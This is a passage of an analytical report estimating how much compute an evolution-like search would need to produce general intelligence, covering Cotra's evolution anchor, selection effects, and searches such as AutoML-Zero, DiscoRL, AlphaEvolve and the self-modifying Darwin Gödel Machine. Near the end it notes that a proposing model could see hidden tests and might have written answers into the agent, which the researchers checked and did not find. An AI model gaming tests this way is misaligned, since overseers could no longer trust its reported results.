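Sempere objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that Cotra counts only the computation done by neurons. A simulation of evolution also has to simulate the environment, because it must work out what each animal senses before it can work out how the animal's neurons respond. Similarly, a program that plays Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network.

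Sempere does not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be, but offers two comparisons. The video game Minecraft needs hardware that can do about 5 x 10^11 FLOP/s, while a modern supercomputer for weather forecasting does about 6 x 10^16. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated that running Minecraft for a billion years would take 5 x 10^27 FLOP, and that running an older atmospheric simulation for as long would take 4 x 10^29. Both are less than a hundred-billionth of 10^41, so adding them barely changes the total.

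The second figure is somewhat too high, because the older computer took only 25 minutes to simulate a day of weather. At that rate, simulating a billion years would take about 10^28 FLOP.

But a single copy of Minecraft is a poor substitute for the surroundings of 10^21 animals. The cost depends on what each animal gets:

| World | Compute for the world (FLOP) | Total with neurons (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
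| One copy of Minecraft | 5 x 10^27 | 10^41 |
| One modern weather supercomputer | 6 x 10^32 | 10^41 |
| As much compute as the neurons | 10^41 | 2 x 10^41 |
| A copy of Minecraft for every animal | 5 x 10^48 | 5 x 10^48 |
| Every atom | 10^60 | 10^60 |

If simulating the environment got as much compute as simulating the neurons, the total would only double, and each square metre of the Earth would have about 2 x 10^10 FLOP/s. That would be enough for quite detailed physics at the scale of a large animal. But divided among the worms, it is only 10^4 FLOP/s each, which is very little for simulating soil, chemicals and other worms.

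Simulating the world may have multiplied POET's compute by 400, so we can't assume that it will take little compute in a search. The same multiplier would raise the evolution anchor to 4 x 10^43 FLOP.

The last row of the table comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, which argues that neurons have no special place in evolution. Computation in a person's brain affects the next generation's genes only through survival and reproduction, just as the heart and gut do. The essay therefore counts atoms: 10^28 in each person, 10^10 people, and a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment. At one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, these numbers multiply to 10^60 FLOP, though the essay gives the total as 10^70.

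Ahuja and Schmidt reply that the factor of 10^6 is arbitrary and that many of the atoms had nothing to do with intelligence. They also think one operation per atom per second is far too few, which would raise the total further. Simulating every atom therefore shows how much compute a faithful copy could require, but it is hardly a practical plan. According to the essay itself, there is little reason to think AI development will run into such a limit.

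Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best world for evolving intelligence is the one that most resembles nature. An artificial world could reward abstract reasoning and problem-solving directly, without including weather or digestion. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate a physically realistic environment. But robots can't operate faster than real time, so Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important parts of evolution this way might take millions of years.

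Sempere suggests looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on this and made little progress. One problem they noticed is that once researchers choose a smaller planet, fewer species and simpler physics, the estimate depends on their guess about what would have been enough for evolution, rather than on what evolution actually used.

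### A ceiling from the Earth's energy

Ege Erdil tried to avoid the question of detail by starting with energy. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain, computation needs energy, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount, called the Landauer limit. The Earth receives and gives off about 4 x 10^24 joules a year. At the limit for a temperature of 3 kelvin, close to that of outer space, this would be enough for about 10^47 erasures a year.

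Erdil then made four rough reductions:

- two or three orders of magnitude, because one FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four or five, because real systems run far above the limit
- two or three, because most of the energy does nothing for evolution
- two, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin

About 10^36 FLOP a year remain, or 10^45 over a billion years. This is an estimate of the most computation evolution could have done with the energy available, though writers sometimes list it beside estimates of the compute needed to simulate the environment. Simulating a natural process can take much more energy than the process itself, so simulating evolution could take more than 10^45 FLOP.

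Ahuja and Schmidt replace the Landauer limit with the efficiency of living things. They reason that a human gets more computation from a joule of energy than the average joule of sunlight produces, since much of that sunlight only warms the air or bounces back into space. Their upper bounds are 2 x 10^40 FLOP using the energy of the whole body and 6 x 10^40 using that of the brain alone. Their best guesses are 2 x 10^37 and 9 x 10^37, respectively.

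These ceilings are slightly below Cotra's estimate but too uncertain to overturn it. A brain uses about 20 watts and, Cotra assumes, performs 10^15 FLOP/s. At that efficiency, the Earth's whole energy budget for a billion years would support 2 x 10^47 FLOP. The ceilings are far below that figure, so they must depend on further reductions, such as the small share of sunlight that reaches living things. Ahuja and Schmidt themselves warn that converting sunlight into FLOP might be "fundamentally flawed".

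### Whether evolution was lucky

Even if evolution on Earth used exactly 10^41 FLOP, it may have succeeded by luck, and a second run with the same compute might fail.

Shulman and Bostrom compare a scenario in which intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one in which it evolves on only one in 10^1000. In both, anyone who wonders how often intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on their own planet, because no one on the other planets can ask. Because of this observation selection effect, human existence proves that evolution can produce intelligence but may be very weak evidence of how often it does.

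How much the evolution of human intelligence reveals about the compute a search would need depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand, each in a numbered room. Someone finds that they are in one of the first ten rooms and wants to know how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption, each person reasons as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists. Before they see their room number, they consider heads and tails equally likely. A room number from one to ten is certain after heads but has a 1 percent chance after tails, so seeing one makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

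Under the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence is also evidence that many people exist. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The low room number cancels this advantage and leaves the odds even.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be many more observers. The effect is so strong that evidence favouring rare intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would barely matter. Shulman and Bostrom admit that many people will object to settling a question about biology this way. The same reasoning would make someone certain that infinitely many observers like them exist, if they initially gave this any nonzero probability.

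Evidence from biology matters more under the self-sampling assumption. The selection effect guarantees that every step towards humans happened at least once, but not that anything happened twice or on other branches of the tree of life. If an ability evolved several times independently, that is therefore good evidence that it was not extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants, after about 100 million years of separate evolution, seem comparable to the great apes in some ways.

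This evidence is weak for the earliest and last steps toward human intelligence. Nervous systems arose only once, so they could have been a very lucky accident, and so could some hidden feature of the shared ancestor. Eyes, for instance, evolved separately in many lines, but they all use proteins and control genes that were already present in a common ancestor. No other animal has reached human-level intelligence, which may be because humans filled that niche first and wiped out their closest competitors, or because the last steps are hard. In slides on the subject, Shulman leaves three explanations open: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from crow or chimp to human is hard, or the common ancestor's brain happened to be unusually easy to extend.

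The timing of evolution gives some further evidence about how many hard steps it involved. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than the whole time a planet is habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in time t is roughly proportional to t^n, so on planets where all n occur, the last tends to come late. The Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion years of habitability left out of about 5.5 billion, so humans appeared after about 80 percent of the time. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21 percent, of the planets where all seven occur would have reached the last one this early. With 20 steps it would be about 1 percent, and with 100 practically none.

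There were therefore probably few hard steps, and at most one since humans and chimpanzees separated some 6 million years ago. But the timing is almost no evidence of how hard each step was. On a planet where intelligence evolved, a step that usually takes ten billion years would have happened at about the same time as one that usually takes a trillion. Even a few hard steps could therefore have required an enormous amount of luck.

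Erdil tried to put a number on this. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he used the economist Robin Hanson's model of alien civilisations that expand through space. In Hanson's median case, one such civilisation arises for every 10^20 planets. The obvious correction would multiply the anchor by 10^20, giving 10^61 FLOP. But a computer search doesn't have to stop when the Sun gets too hot. Since the chance grows as t^n, one long run is far more efficient than many short ones. Bringing the chance from one in 10^20 to near certainty takes about 10^(20/n) times as long:

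| Hard steps | Run length needed | Corrected anchor (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 million times as long | 5 x 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 times as long | 2 x 10^44 |
| 12 | 50 times as long | 5 x 10^42 |

Erdil puts the correction at up to six orders of magnitude. He argues that no correction is necessary if everything important for general intelligence developed in the last 10 million years, because hard steps should be about 300 million years apart. In that case, a search could start from something like an ape, but Clune wants to start from almost nothing. The correction also depends heavily on Hanson's model, so six orders of magnitude is not a firm maximum.

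### Why a search might need less compute than evolution

Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps genes spread, and a larger brain often doesn't, because it uses energy and takes longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom note that much selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. In dangerous places, animals die young and have little time to benefit from learning. An artificial search could select for intelligence alone and use tests that gradually get harder, although Clune's warning about misleading rewards applies to that too.

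Natural selection also wasted many trials. Mutations that had always been fatal kept occurring, and the effects of one mutation did not guide which similar ones occurred later. Luck often determined which animals survived, so a small advantage showed only over many lives. Cotra adds that populations were as large as food and space allowed, which was probably far larger than an efficient search would need. A search that got the same result with a thousandth of the population would reduce the compute needed by three orders of magnitude.

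Very little of what an animal learned reached its offspring. By Cotra's figures, a human brain does about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32, yet a child's genes contain none of the parents' memories or skills. People pass on knowledge through teaching and language, but those appeared very late in evolution. A computer search could copy a trained network into the next generation, as POET does when it moves a controller to a new course. This might save a lot of compute, though a search that copies too much could end up with systems that contain a lot of knowledge but learn badly, one of Byrnes's concerns.

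Evolution's generations were also slow. Testing a design takes about 1,800 times as much computation if its value shows only after five years of life rather than after a day. Shorter tests could therefore reduce the computation by about three orders of magnitude, if they still identified the right designs.

Few people have tried to add up such savings. Shulman and Bostrom say the total "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" and that they find no good basis for choosing. Reducing Cotra's figure by these amounts gives 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The last is a fiftieth of what AlexNet used in 2012, so savings of 25 orders of magnitude can't be right unless the starting figure is much higher than Cotra's.

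Cotra's genome anchor comes closest to a priced version of a more efficient evolution. It keeps evolution's long tests but assumes that training can adjust a compact, genome-like design directly. The human genome holds about 7.5 x 10^8 bytes, so the model has that many parameters. Suppose it needs about one test per parameter, each test lasts five years, or 1.6 x 10^8 seconds, and the model runs at 10^16 FLOP/s:

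7.5 x 10^8 x 1.6 x 10^8 x 10^16 = 1.2 x 10^33 FLOP

This is eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, but achieving that saving would require a network in which very few parameters control a great deal of computation. Nobody knows how to build such a network or whether ordinary training would work on it. Cotra doubted that researchers could design one quickly, since it would already have saved them a lot of compute on ordinary tasks.

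GPT-6 Astra's success is good evidence that hand design needs far less compute than evolution did, but weak evidence about a search that starts without human knowledge. GPT-6 Astra can write programs after a training run that used as much compute as a minute and a half of evolution. However, it learned from text that people wrote, in a network that people designed, and both depended on human intelligence that evolution had already produced.

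### How to use the estimate

For planning, a range is safer than a single figure:

| Case | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A genome-like design that trains well | 10^33 |
| Evolution with savings of five orders of magnitude | 10^36 |
| Nervous systems alone, with no savings | 10^41 |
| The same with six hard steps and Hanson's median case | 2 x 10^44 |
| Nervous systems and a copy of Minecraft for each animal | 5 x 10^48 |

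The top and bottom rows differ by more than 15 orders of magnitude, more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the evolution anchor. Multiplying together the factors that raise the estimate and leaving out those that lower it would widen the range further, but few people expect a search to copy all of evolution's waste and gain nothing from design.

The estimate is precise enough to show that repeating evolution neuron by neuron is far beyond any existing computer. Even the lowest total in the sensitivity test, 3 x 10^39 FLOP, is about three trillion times GPT-6 Astra's training compute. Sceptics who think 10^41 FLOP is too little need to say whether the extra compute is for simulating neurons, simulating the environment, or allowing for the possibility that evolution got lucky.

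The estimate doesn't show that a search would succeed with 10^41 FLOP, because someone would still need to build the right environments. The search could also require far more compute than this if the environment had to be simulated in detail, or if evolution was very lucky to produce intelligence.

It is also unsafe to assume that a fraction of the estimated compute would produce the same fraction of the progress. The human and chimpanzee lineages split after 99 percent of the 600 million years had passed. A search that followed the same path at the same pace would use 99 percent of its compute to reach their common ancestor, and its results up to that point might give little sign that general intelligence was close.

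Forecasters also need to avoid counting the same savings twice. This happens if they lower the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude because they expect better algorithms to beat natural selection, and then count those algorithms again as growth in effective compute.

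## What the searches run so far cost and found

Evolution produced general intelligence, but nobody can measure closely how much compute that took. Artificial searches for better learners are much better documented. None has come near general intelligence, so they don't show how much compute it would take to find it. Their records do show how many candidates a search tried and how much compute it used, and they make it possible to check how much people had decided before the search began.

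### Architecture search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le trained a small recurrent network, the controller, to design image-recognition networks. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of filters (the small detectors in a convolutional network) from four options each, and which earlier layers to connect to it. The search program then built the network, trained it for 50 passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on held-back photographs. The controller's reward depended on the network's accuracy in this test, so it proposed better networks over time.

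The filter options alone allow 64 versions of each layer, or more than 10^27 different networks with 15 layers. The search trained 12,800 of them. After further tuning of settings such as the learning rate, the best one misclassified 3.65 percent of the test photographs. The most similar hand-designed network misclassified 3.74 percent, and the best hand-designed one 3.46 percent.

According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a review of the field, the search took 800 GPUs two weeks. OpenAI put its compute at 22 petaflop/s-days, or 1.9 x 10^21 FLOP. The two figures agree well if the GPUs were Nvidia K40s, which have a peak speed of about 4.3 x 10^12 FLOP/s, because they then imply a utilisation of 46 percent.

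In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) used evolution instead of a controller. Their program kept a population of 100 networks. In each cycle it picked 25 at random, copied the most accurate one, changed a connection or an operation in the copy, trained it and added it to the population. It then removed the oldest network rather than the least accurate one, which kept the search from settling too early on a few good designs.

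One search trained 20,000 small networks on 450 K40 GPUs in about seven days. At 30 percent utilisation, it used about 3.5 x 10^20 FLOP. The researchers enlarged the winning design, AmoebaNet-A, and trained it on ImageNet, where its first guess was right for 83.9 percent of the photographs. That was a record, and the first time an evolved image classifier had beaten hand-designed ones.

But people had already made most of the design decisions. Every candidate was a stack of two kinds of module in a fixed order. Evolution varied only the five pairs of operations inside each kind of module and how they were connected. The operations came from a short list that people already knew to be useful. The researchers chose the size of the final network and trained its weights in the ordinary way.

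In 2018, a method called ENAS cut the computation needed for such searches about a thousandfold by sharing weights among candidates. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, then tried random search, which picks candidates without using the results of earlier tests. With early stopping, it did at least as well as ENAS on both standard tests. Random search with shared weights did better still and set a record for architecture search on one of the tests.

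In the AmoebaNet experiments, evolution clearly beat random search, so the search method does sometimes matter. It often matters little because researchers had built these search spaces to be dense with good designs, as Esteban Real, the AmoebaNet study's lead author, and colleagues later pointed out. People had in effect done most of the searching when they chose the space. The thousandfold saving is therefore little help in estimating how much compute a search would need if people did much less of that work beforehand.

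### Evolving a learning algorithm from basic operations

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of that help. Each candidate was a whole learning program with three parts, which set up the memory, made a prediction, and learned from the right answer. All three parts started empty, and evolution could fill them with 65 kinds of instruction, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. The researchers left out any instruction that requires calculus, so a program could learn by gradients only if evolution built them from the other instructions.

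Even for a trivial task, good programs in this space can be as rare as one in 10^12. To fit a simple linear relationship, random search needed about 10^7 attempts for each acceptable program, even after the researchers had cut the list of instructions and fixed the program's length to match a known solution. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient. On nonlinear data, random search found no acceptable programs.

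The main experiment ran for five days on 10,000 processor cores. Each core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, partly because the system skipped programs that behaved like earlier ones. At that pace, the search would have covered between 10^13 and 4 x 10^13 programs, though its larger tasks probably slowed it down. If each core ran at 10^10 FLOP/s, the total was about 4 x 10^19 FLOP, or about 90 times AlexNet's training compute.

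The best program distinguished two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs with 84.1 percent accuracy, compared with 82.2 percent for a simple two-layer neural network given the same amount of tuning. The search had rediscovered several known techniques, including averaging the weights during training and scaling every gradient to the same length. This is impressive for a search that began with empty programs, but the network it beat was far below the standard of 2020, and the search space could not express convolution.

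The study's best-known result, the rediscovery of backpropagation (the backward pass of ordinary training), came from a separate experiment in which the researchers gave the search more help. They allowed only instructions that a two-layer network needs and generated the data with two-layer networks.

Real and colleagues also ran a simplified version of the AutoML-Zero search with different amounts of compute. They compared plain evolution with an improved version in which processes exchanged programs, skipped duplicates, used a second dataset and stopped testing poor candidates early.

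| Processes | Accuracy with plain evolution | Accuracy with the improvements | Improved runs that beat a simple neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.0% | 70.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 71.4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 70.3% | 73.8% | 53% |

A hundred times as much compute barely helped plain evolution. With the improvements, the same increase took the search from never beating a simple neural network to beating it about half the time. Whether more compute produces better designs therefore depends heavily on how people set up the search, which a projection of compute alone leaves out.

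### Reinforcement learning rules found by machine

A search can also adjust a learning rule with gradients, so that every trial shows which way to change it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a machine could find alternatives to basic ideas in reinforcement learning, such as the value function. The search learned a rule on simple worlds like grids, and the rule then worked on Atari games.

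Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published a much larger version, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. In DiscoRL, the learning rule is itself a neural network, the meta-network. The search works like this:

1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a useless learning rule.
2. Many agents each play their own game, and the meta-network sets the targets that they learn from.
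3. The program measures how well the agents do after learning.
4. It calculates how each weight of the meta-network affected that result, by following gradients back through the agents' own learning, and adjusts the weights.

The agents also make extra predictions that have no meaning at first, and the search determines what the agents should predict. Some of these predictions came to signal large upcoming rewards.

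Oh and colleagues found a first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They then added two more collections of games to find a second rule, Disco103, and tested both on games they hadn't used to find either one, such as NetHack and Sokoban. The discovered rules matched or beat the best hand-designed ones on several hard benchmarks, and using more varied games produced better rules.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. Each core has a peak speed of about 6 x 10^13 FLOP/s, so at 30 percent utilisation the search used about 8 x 10^21 FLOP, a fortieth of GPT-3's training compute.

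DiscoRL is the best evidence so far against Byrnes's expectation that people will keep inventing the learning rules. The formula that Co-Reyes and colleagues found in 2021 held at most 104 bits, while DiscoRL's rule is a whole neural network. In Clune's terms, DiscoRL searched over learning algorithms, while people supplied the architectures (the agents' networks) and the environments (103 games). People also supplied the method that trains the meta-network.

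Gaspard, an independent researcher, tried to automate the design of the environments as well. In each of the GREMLIN games, a random neural network determines how the state changes after an action, and other random networks determine the reward. Gaspard kept only games on which the standard algorithm Double DQN beat simple fixed patterns of action, then trained a learning rule on 16 of them. This took 616 GPU-hours, or at most about 6 x 10^19 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the estimate for Disco103.

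The rule improved on its random starting point on all 26 games in the study, including six that people had designed. But it lost to DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2013, on all six of those and on all 16 games it had trained on. On Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the rule averaged 47 points and DQN averaged 188. Gaspard can't tell whether the rule needed more varied games or more training. Because there was only one discovery run, it is also hard to know how much of the result was luck.

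### Language models that propose the changes

AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random. A language model trained on a lot of code can instead suggest changes that are likely to make sense. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this idea to Evolution through Large Models, which used such a model to make the mutations in an evolutionary search.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known system of this kind. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. In each round, AlphaEvolve shows a language model some earlier programs from a database, along with their scores. The model writes a change, the scoring program tests it, and AlphaEvolve adds the new version to the database.

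AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of suggestions from small models and could evolve only 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve uses much better models, needs only thousands of suggestions, and can evolve hundreds of lines. With so few suggestions to test, it can use about 100 hours of computing on each.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 x 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Finding it took 15 mutations, according to Google DeepMind (2025). On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75 percent of the time and improved on it about 20 percent of the time.

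AlphaEvolve also worked on the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that it sped up one multiplication routine by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. The run still needs the same number of FLOP, but the chips finish sooner. On a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, the time saved would be enough for another 9 x 10^24 FLOP, about 30 times GPT-3's training compute. Small discoveries can therefore make a search worthwhile, but a faster multiplication routine is a much smaller discovery than a new kind of learner.

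Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve since July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025). Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses from physics to electricity grids. The method does not depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and did well with openly available models.

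### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program its user provides. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues, including Clune, had a coding agent improve itself. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

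The first agent was a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system:

1. chose an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far
2. had another model, OpenAI's o1, read the log of a failed task and propose one improvement
3. had the chosen agent make that improvement to its own code
4. tested the new agent on programming tasks, and archived it if it could still edit code.

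Agents with high scores are more likely to become parents, but less so once they have had many working children. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, an agent that solves half of the tasks gets a weight of 0.5 if it has no children and 0.1 if it has four. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no children gets 0.05, so weak agents still have a chance. That chance mattered because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. A search that always built on its latest version did worse, which fits Clune's warning that a step toward a good design can look like a step backward.

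The score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The final agent was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent, but not as good as the leading commercial ones. The changes also helped other models. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 percent of the tasks with the original tools and 59.5 percent with the evolved ones.

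Zhang and colleagues' run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. At $2 an hour, that would rent an H100 for 11,000 hours, enough for 1.6 x 10^22 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. The run probably used much less, since the price of using a language model includes the seller's margin and chips run far below that utilisation when they generate text. Most of the money probably went on testing. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost $350, so testing all 80 agents that way would have cost $28,000, more than the whole run. They saved money by giving each agent ten tasks first and dropping those that failed.

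Some of the improvement may come from using more compute, since making several attempts at a task takes more compute and the better agents did cost more to run. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler versions of the search, which cost only about $10,000 each.

People chose the language model, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents, and the model never changed. Later systems relax some of these constraints. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit its own self-improvement procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, rather than the agent's own score.

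Zhang and colleagues would eventually like agents to rewrite the code that trains their language model, but left this out because it takes so much compute. Training 80 candidates would take 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP if each used as much compute as GPT-3, and 7.5 x 10^28 FLOP if each used as much as GPT-6 Astra.

### AI agents that do machine learning research

Other agents already work on learning algorithms, though at a small scale. Karpathy's agent, for example, found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, or about 1 in 35. Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve to look for learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that AlphaEvolve found a new variant of a standard method that beat the best existing ones.

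Agents like these need problems to practise on. *DiscoGen* (2026) introduces a generator of research tasks in which an agent has to find a better algorithm, in areas such as reinforcement learning, image classification and predicting greenhouse gas emissions. The generator somewhat resembles the environment generator Clune wants, but it produces machine learning problems on subjects that people chose.

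The project used about 35,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips and about $1,600 of language model use. At $2 an hour, the chips would cost $70,000, more than 40 times as much as the models. Testing ideas costs much more than generating them when each one needs a training run. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips could have done 5 x 10^22 FLOP, although small experiments often leave a chip partly idle.

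### What informed proposals save

| Search | Candidates | Compute (FLOP) | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 networks | 2 x 10^21 | The kinds of layer, the learning rule and the data |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000 networks | 3.5 x 10^20 | The same, and the outer structure |
| AutoML-Zero | About 10^13 programs | 4 x 10^19 | 65 instructions, the three-part form and the data |
| Disco103 | One rule, adjusted by gradients | 8 x 10^21 | The games, the agents' networks and the outer loop |
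| GREMLIN | One rule, adjusted by gradients | Under 6 x 10^19 | The recipe for the games, the agents' networks and the outer loop |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 agents | Under 2 x 10^22, plus the models' pre-training | The language models, the benchmark and the outer loop |

The Darwin Gödel Machine tried about a hundred billion times fewer candidates than AutoML-Zero. Their tasks were too different for this to be a fair measure of efficiency, but it shows how far a language model can reduce the number of trials.

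Each proposal from a language model takes much more compute, though. If a model with 100 billion active parameters processes 10,000 tokens to suggest one change, it uses 2 x 10^15 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Testing a program in AutoML-Zero took only a few million FLOP, so one suggestion would use as much compute as hundreds of millions of tests. Even if only one program in 10^12 were any good, the language model would have to find one within about a thousand suggestions to use less compute than testing programs until one worked.

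The balance changes when a test involves real training. Suppose each test takes 10^18 FLOP, about twice AlexNet's training compute, and that informed proposals reduce the number of trials from a million to a thousand:

- blind search: 1,000,000 x 10^18 = 10^24 FLOP
- guided search: 1,000 x (10^18 + 2 x 10^15) = 10^21 FLOP

The proposals now add only 0.2 percent to the compute used for testing, and the search takes a thousandth of the compute. If pre-training the language model took 10^25 FLOP, about ten such searches would save that much. If each test took 10^20 FLOP, a single search would save ten times that much. In practice, developers have already trained these models for other purposes, so a search can use them without any new pre-training.

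The thousandfold reduction is an assumption. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve differ by about that much, but no one has measured such a reduction in a search that trains large models.

### Whether this is still a search from simple beginnings

On one view, a search that uses Claude or Gemini to make its mutations is just a new way of doing hand design, because it depends on earlier hand design and on human writing, including thousands of papers on machine learning.

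Byrnes's argument about information supports this. Picking the best of 80 agents gives about 6 bits, far too little to specify a new editing tool, so nearly all the information in the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements came from the language models. A guided search avoids his limit on the information gained from trials only by using what people already knew. AutoML-Zero came much closer to starting from scratch, and its best result was a classifier slightly better than a two-layer network.

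The case for the other answer is that the goal never required a simple starting point. Clune wants to remove human designers as the bottleneck, and in 2019 he suggested that a search could draw tasks from textbooks and videos. Zhang and colleagues present their work as a step towards AI-generating algorithms. Evolution also built on its own products, since brains that could learn and teach made later progress much faster. If a search someday redesigns and retrains the model that makes its proposals, little of the original human design may remain.

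That has not happened yet, since the language models in the Darwin Gödel Machine stayed frozen. The distinction also affects compute estimates. Evolution is evidence that a search from simple beginnings can succeed, but not that a search guided by a language model will. There is also no reason to think a guided search needs anything like 10^41 FLOP. It may need far less, or it may stop improving once it has used up the ideas in the model's training data.

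### How the gains fail

Programs discovered on small inputs can work poorly on larger ones. AutoML-Zero evolved its programs on images reduced to a few dozen or a few hundred numbers, then tested the best on full images of 3,072 numbers. In some programs, evolution had set the learning rate equal to the length of a vector, because that happened to be a good value on the small tasks. On larger inputs the vector had a different length, and accuracy could drop dramatically. Real and colleagues had to find such lines of code by hand and replace them with a number they could tune.

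A rule that is excellent in the conditions of its discovery can also do worse than an older rule at a smaller scale. Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL's rules still worked when they trained much larger agents on more data. But when Gaspard used Disco103 to train very small agents for a short time, it lost to DQN on four of six games, scoring 1.6 on Breakout to DQN's 9.2. The test was harsh, since the agents read the game's memory instead of its screen and trained for far fewer steps than Disco103's designers had intended.

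Searches also overfit, producing programs that do well on the test tasks but lack the general skill. When AutoML-Zero had to imitate a single neural network, it wrote that network's weights into the program. It had to be tested on many different networks, up to 100, before it produced a program that could learn the weights. A search for general intelligence would need a great variety of tasks for the same reason, and every extra task adds to the computation needed for testing.

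The Darwin Gödel Machine shows a milder form of this. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 tasks used to select it, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. Some decline is normal, because an agent selected for its high score was probably also lucky on those tasks. On SWE-bench, the first 60 tasks all came from two software projects, Django and Sphinx.

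The model that proposed improvements also had access to the hidden tests for the task it was analysing, so it could have written the answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand and found no sign of this. The agent developed on SWE-bench also raised the original score on Polyglot from 14.2 to 28.9 percent, which it could not have done by memorising SWE-bench answers.

The last limit is that a computer must be able to score the answers. AlphaEvolve works only on problems that meet this condition, so Novikov and colleagues excluded those that need manual experiments. Even in mathematics, writing the scoring program can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

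Programming is an unusually convenient test for coding agents, because an agent that gets better at it should also get better at rewriting itself. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption. It is plausible for a change like a better editing tool, but much less plausible for a new way to learn, which can take weeks of training to judge and which no software benchmark measures.

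## Comparing what a search needs with what will be available

On the need side, Cotra's evolution anchor is about 10^41 FLOP. On the supply side, GPT-6 Astra's training run, the largest in Epoch AI's database, used about 9.4 x 10^26. Dividing one by the other gives the gap:

10^41 / (9.4 x 10^26) = 1.06 x 10^14

The gap is 14.0 orders of magnitude. Dividing it by the yearly growth in supply, also in orders of magnitude, gives the number of years needed to close it. Three of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI, and the other is the rate at which the compute record grew from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra.

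| Growth of supply | Orders of magnitude per year | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year (largest language models) | 0.70 | 20 | 2046 |
| 3.6x a year (the record since GPT-3) | 0.56 | 25 | 2051 |
| 2.5x a year (chips sold each quarter) | 0.40 | 35 | 2061 |
| 1.49x a year (chip performance per dollar) | 0.17 | 81 | 2107 |

The bottom row describes a developer whose budget never grows and who relies on better chips alone.

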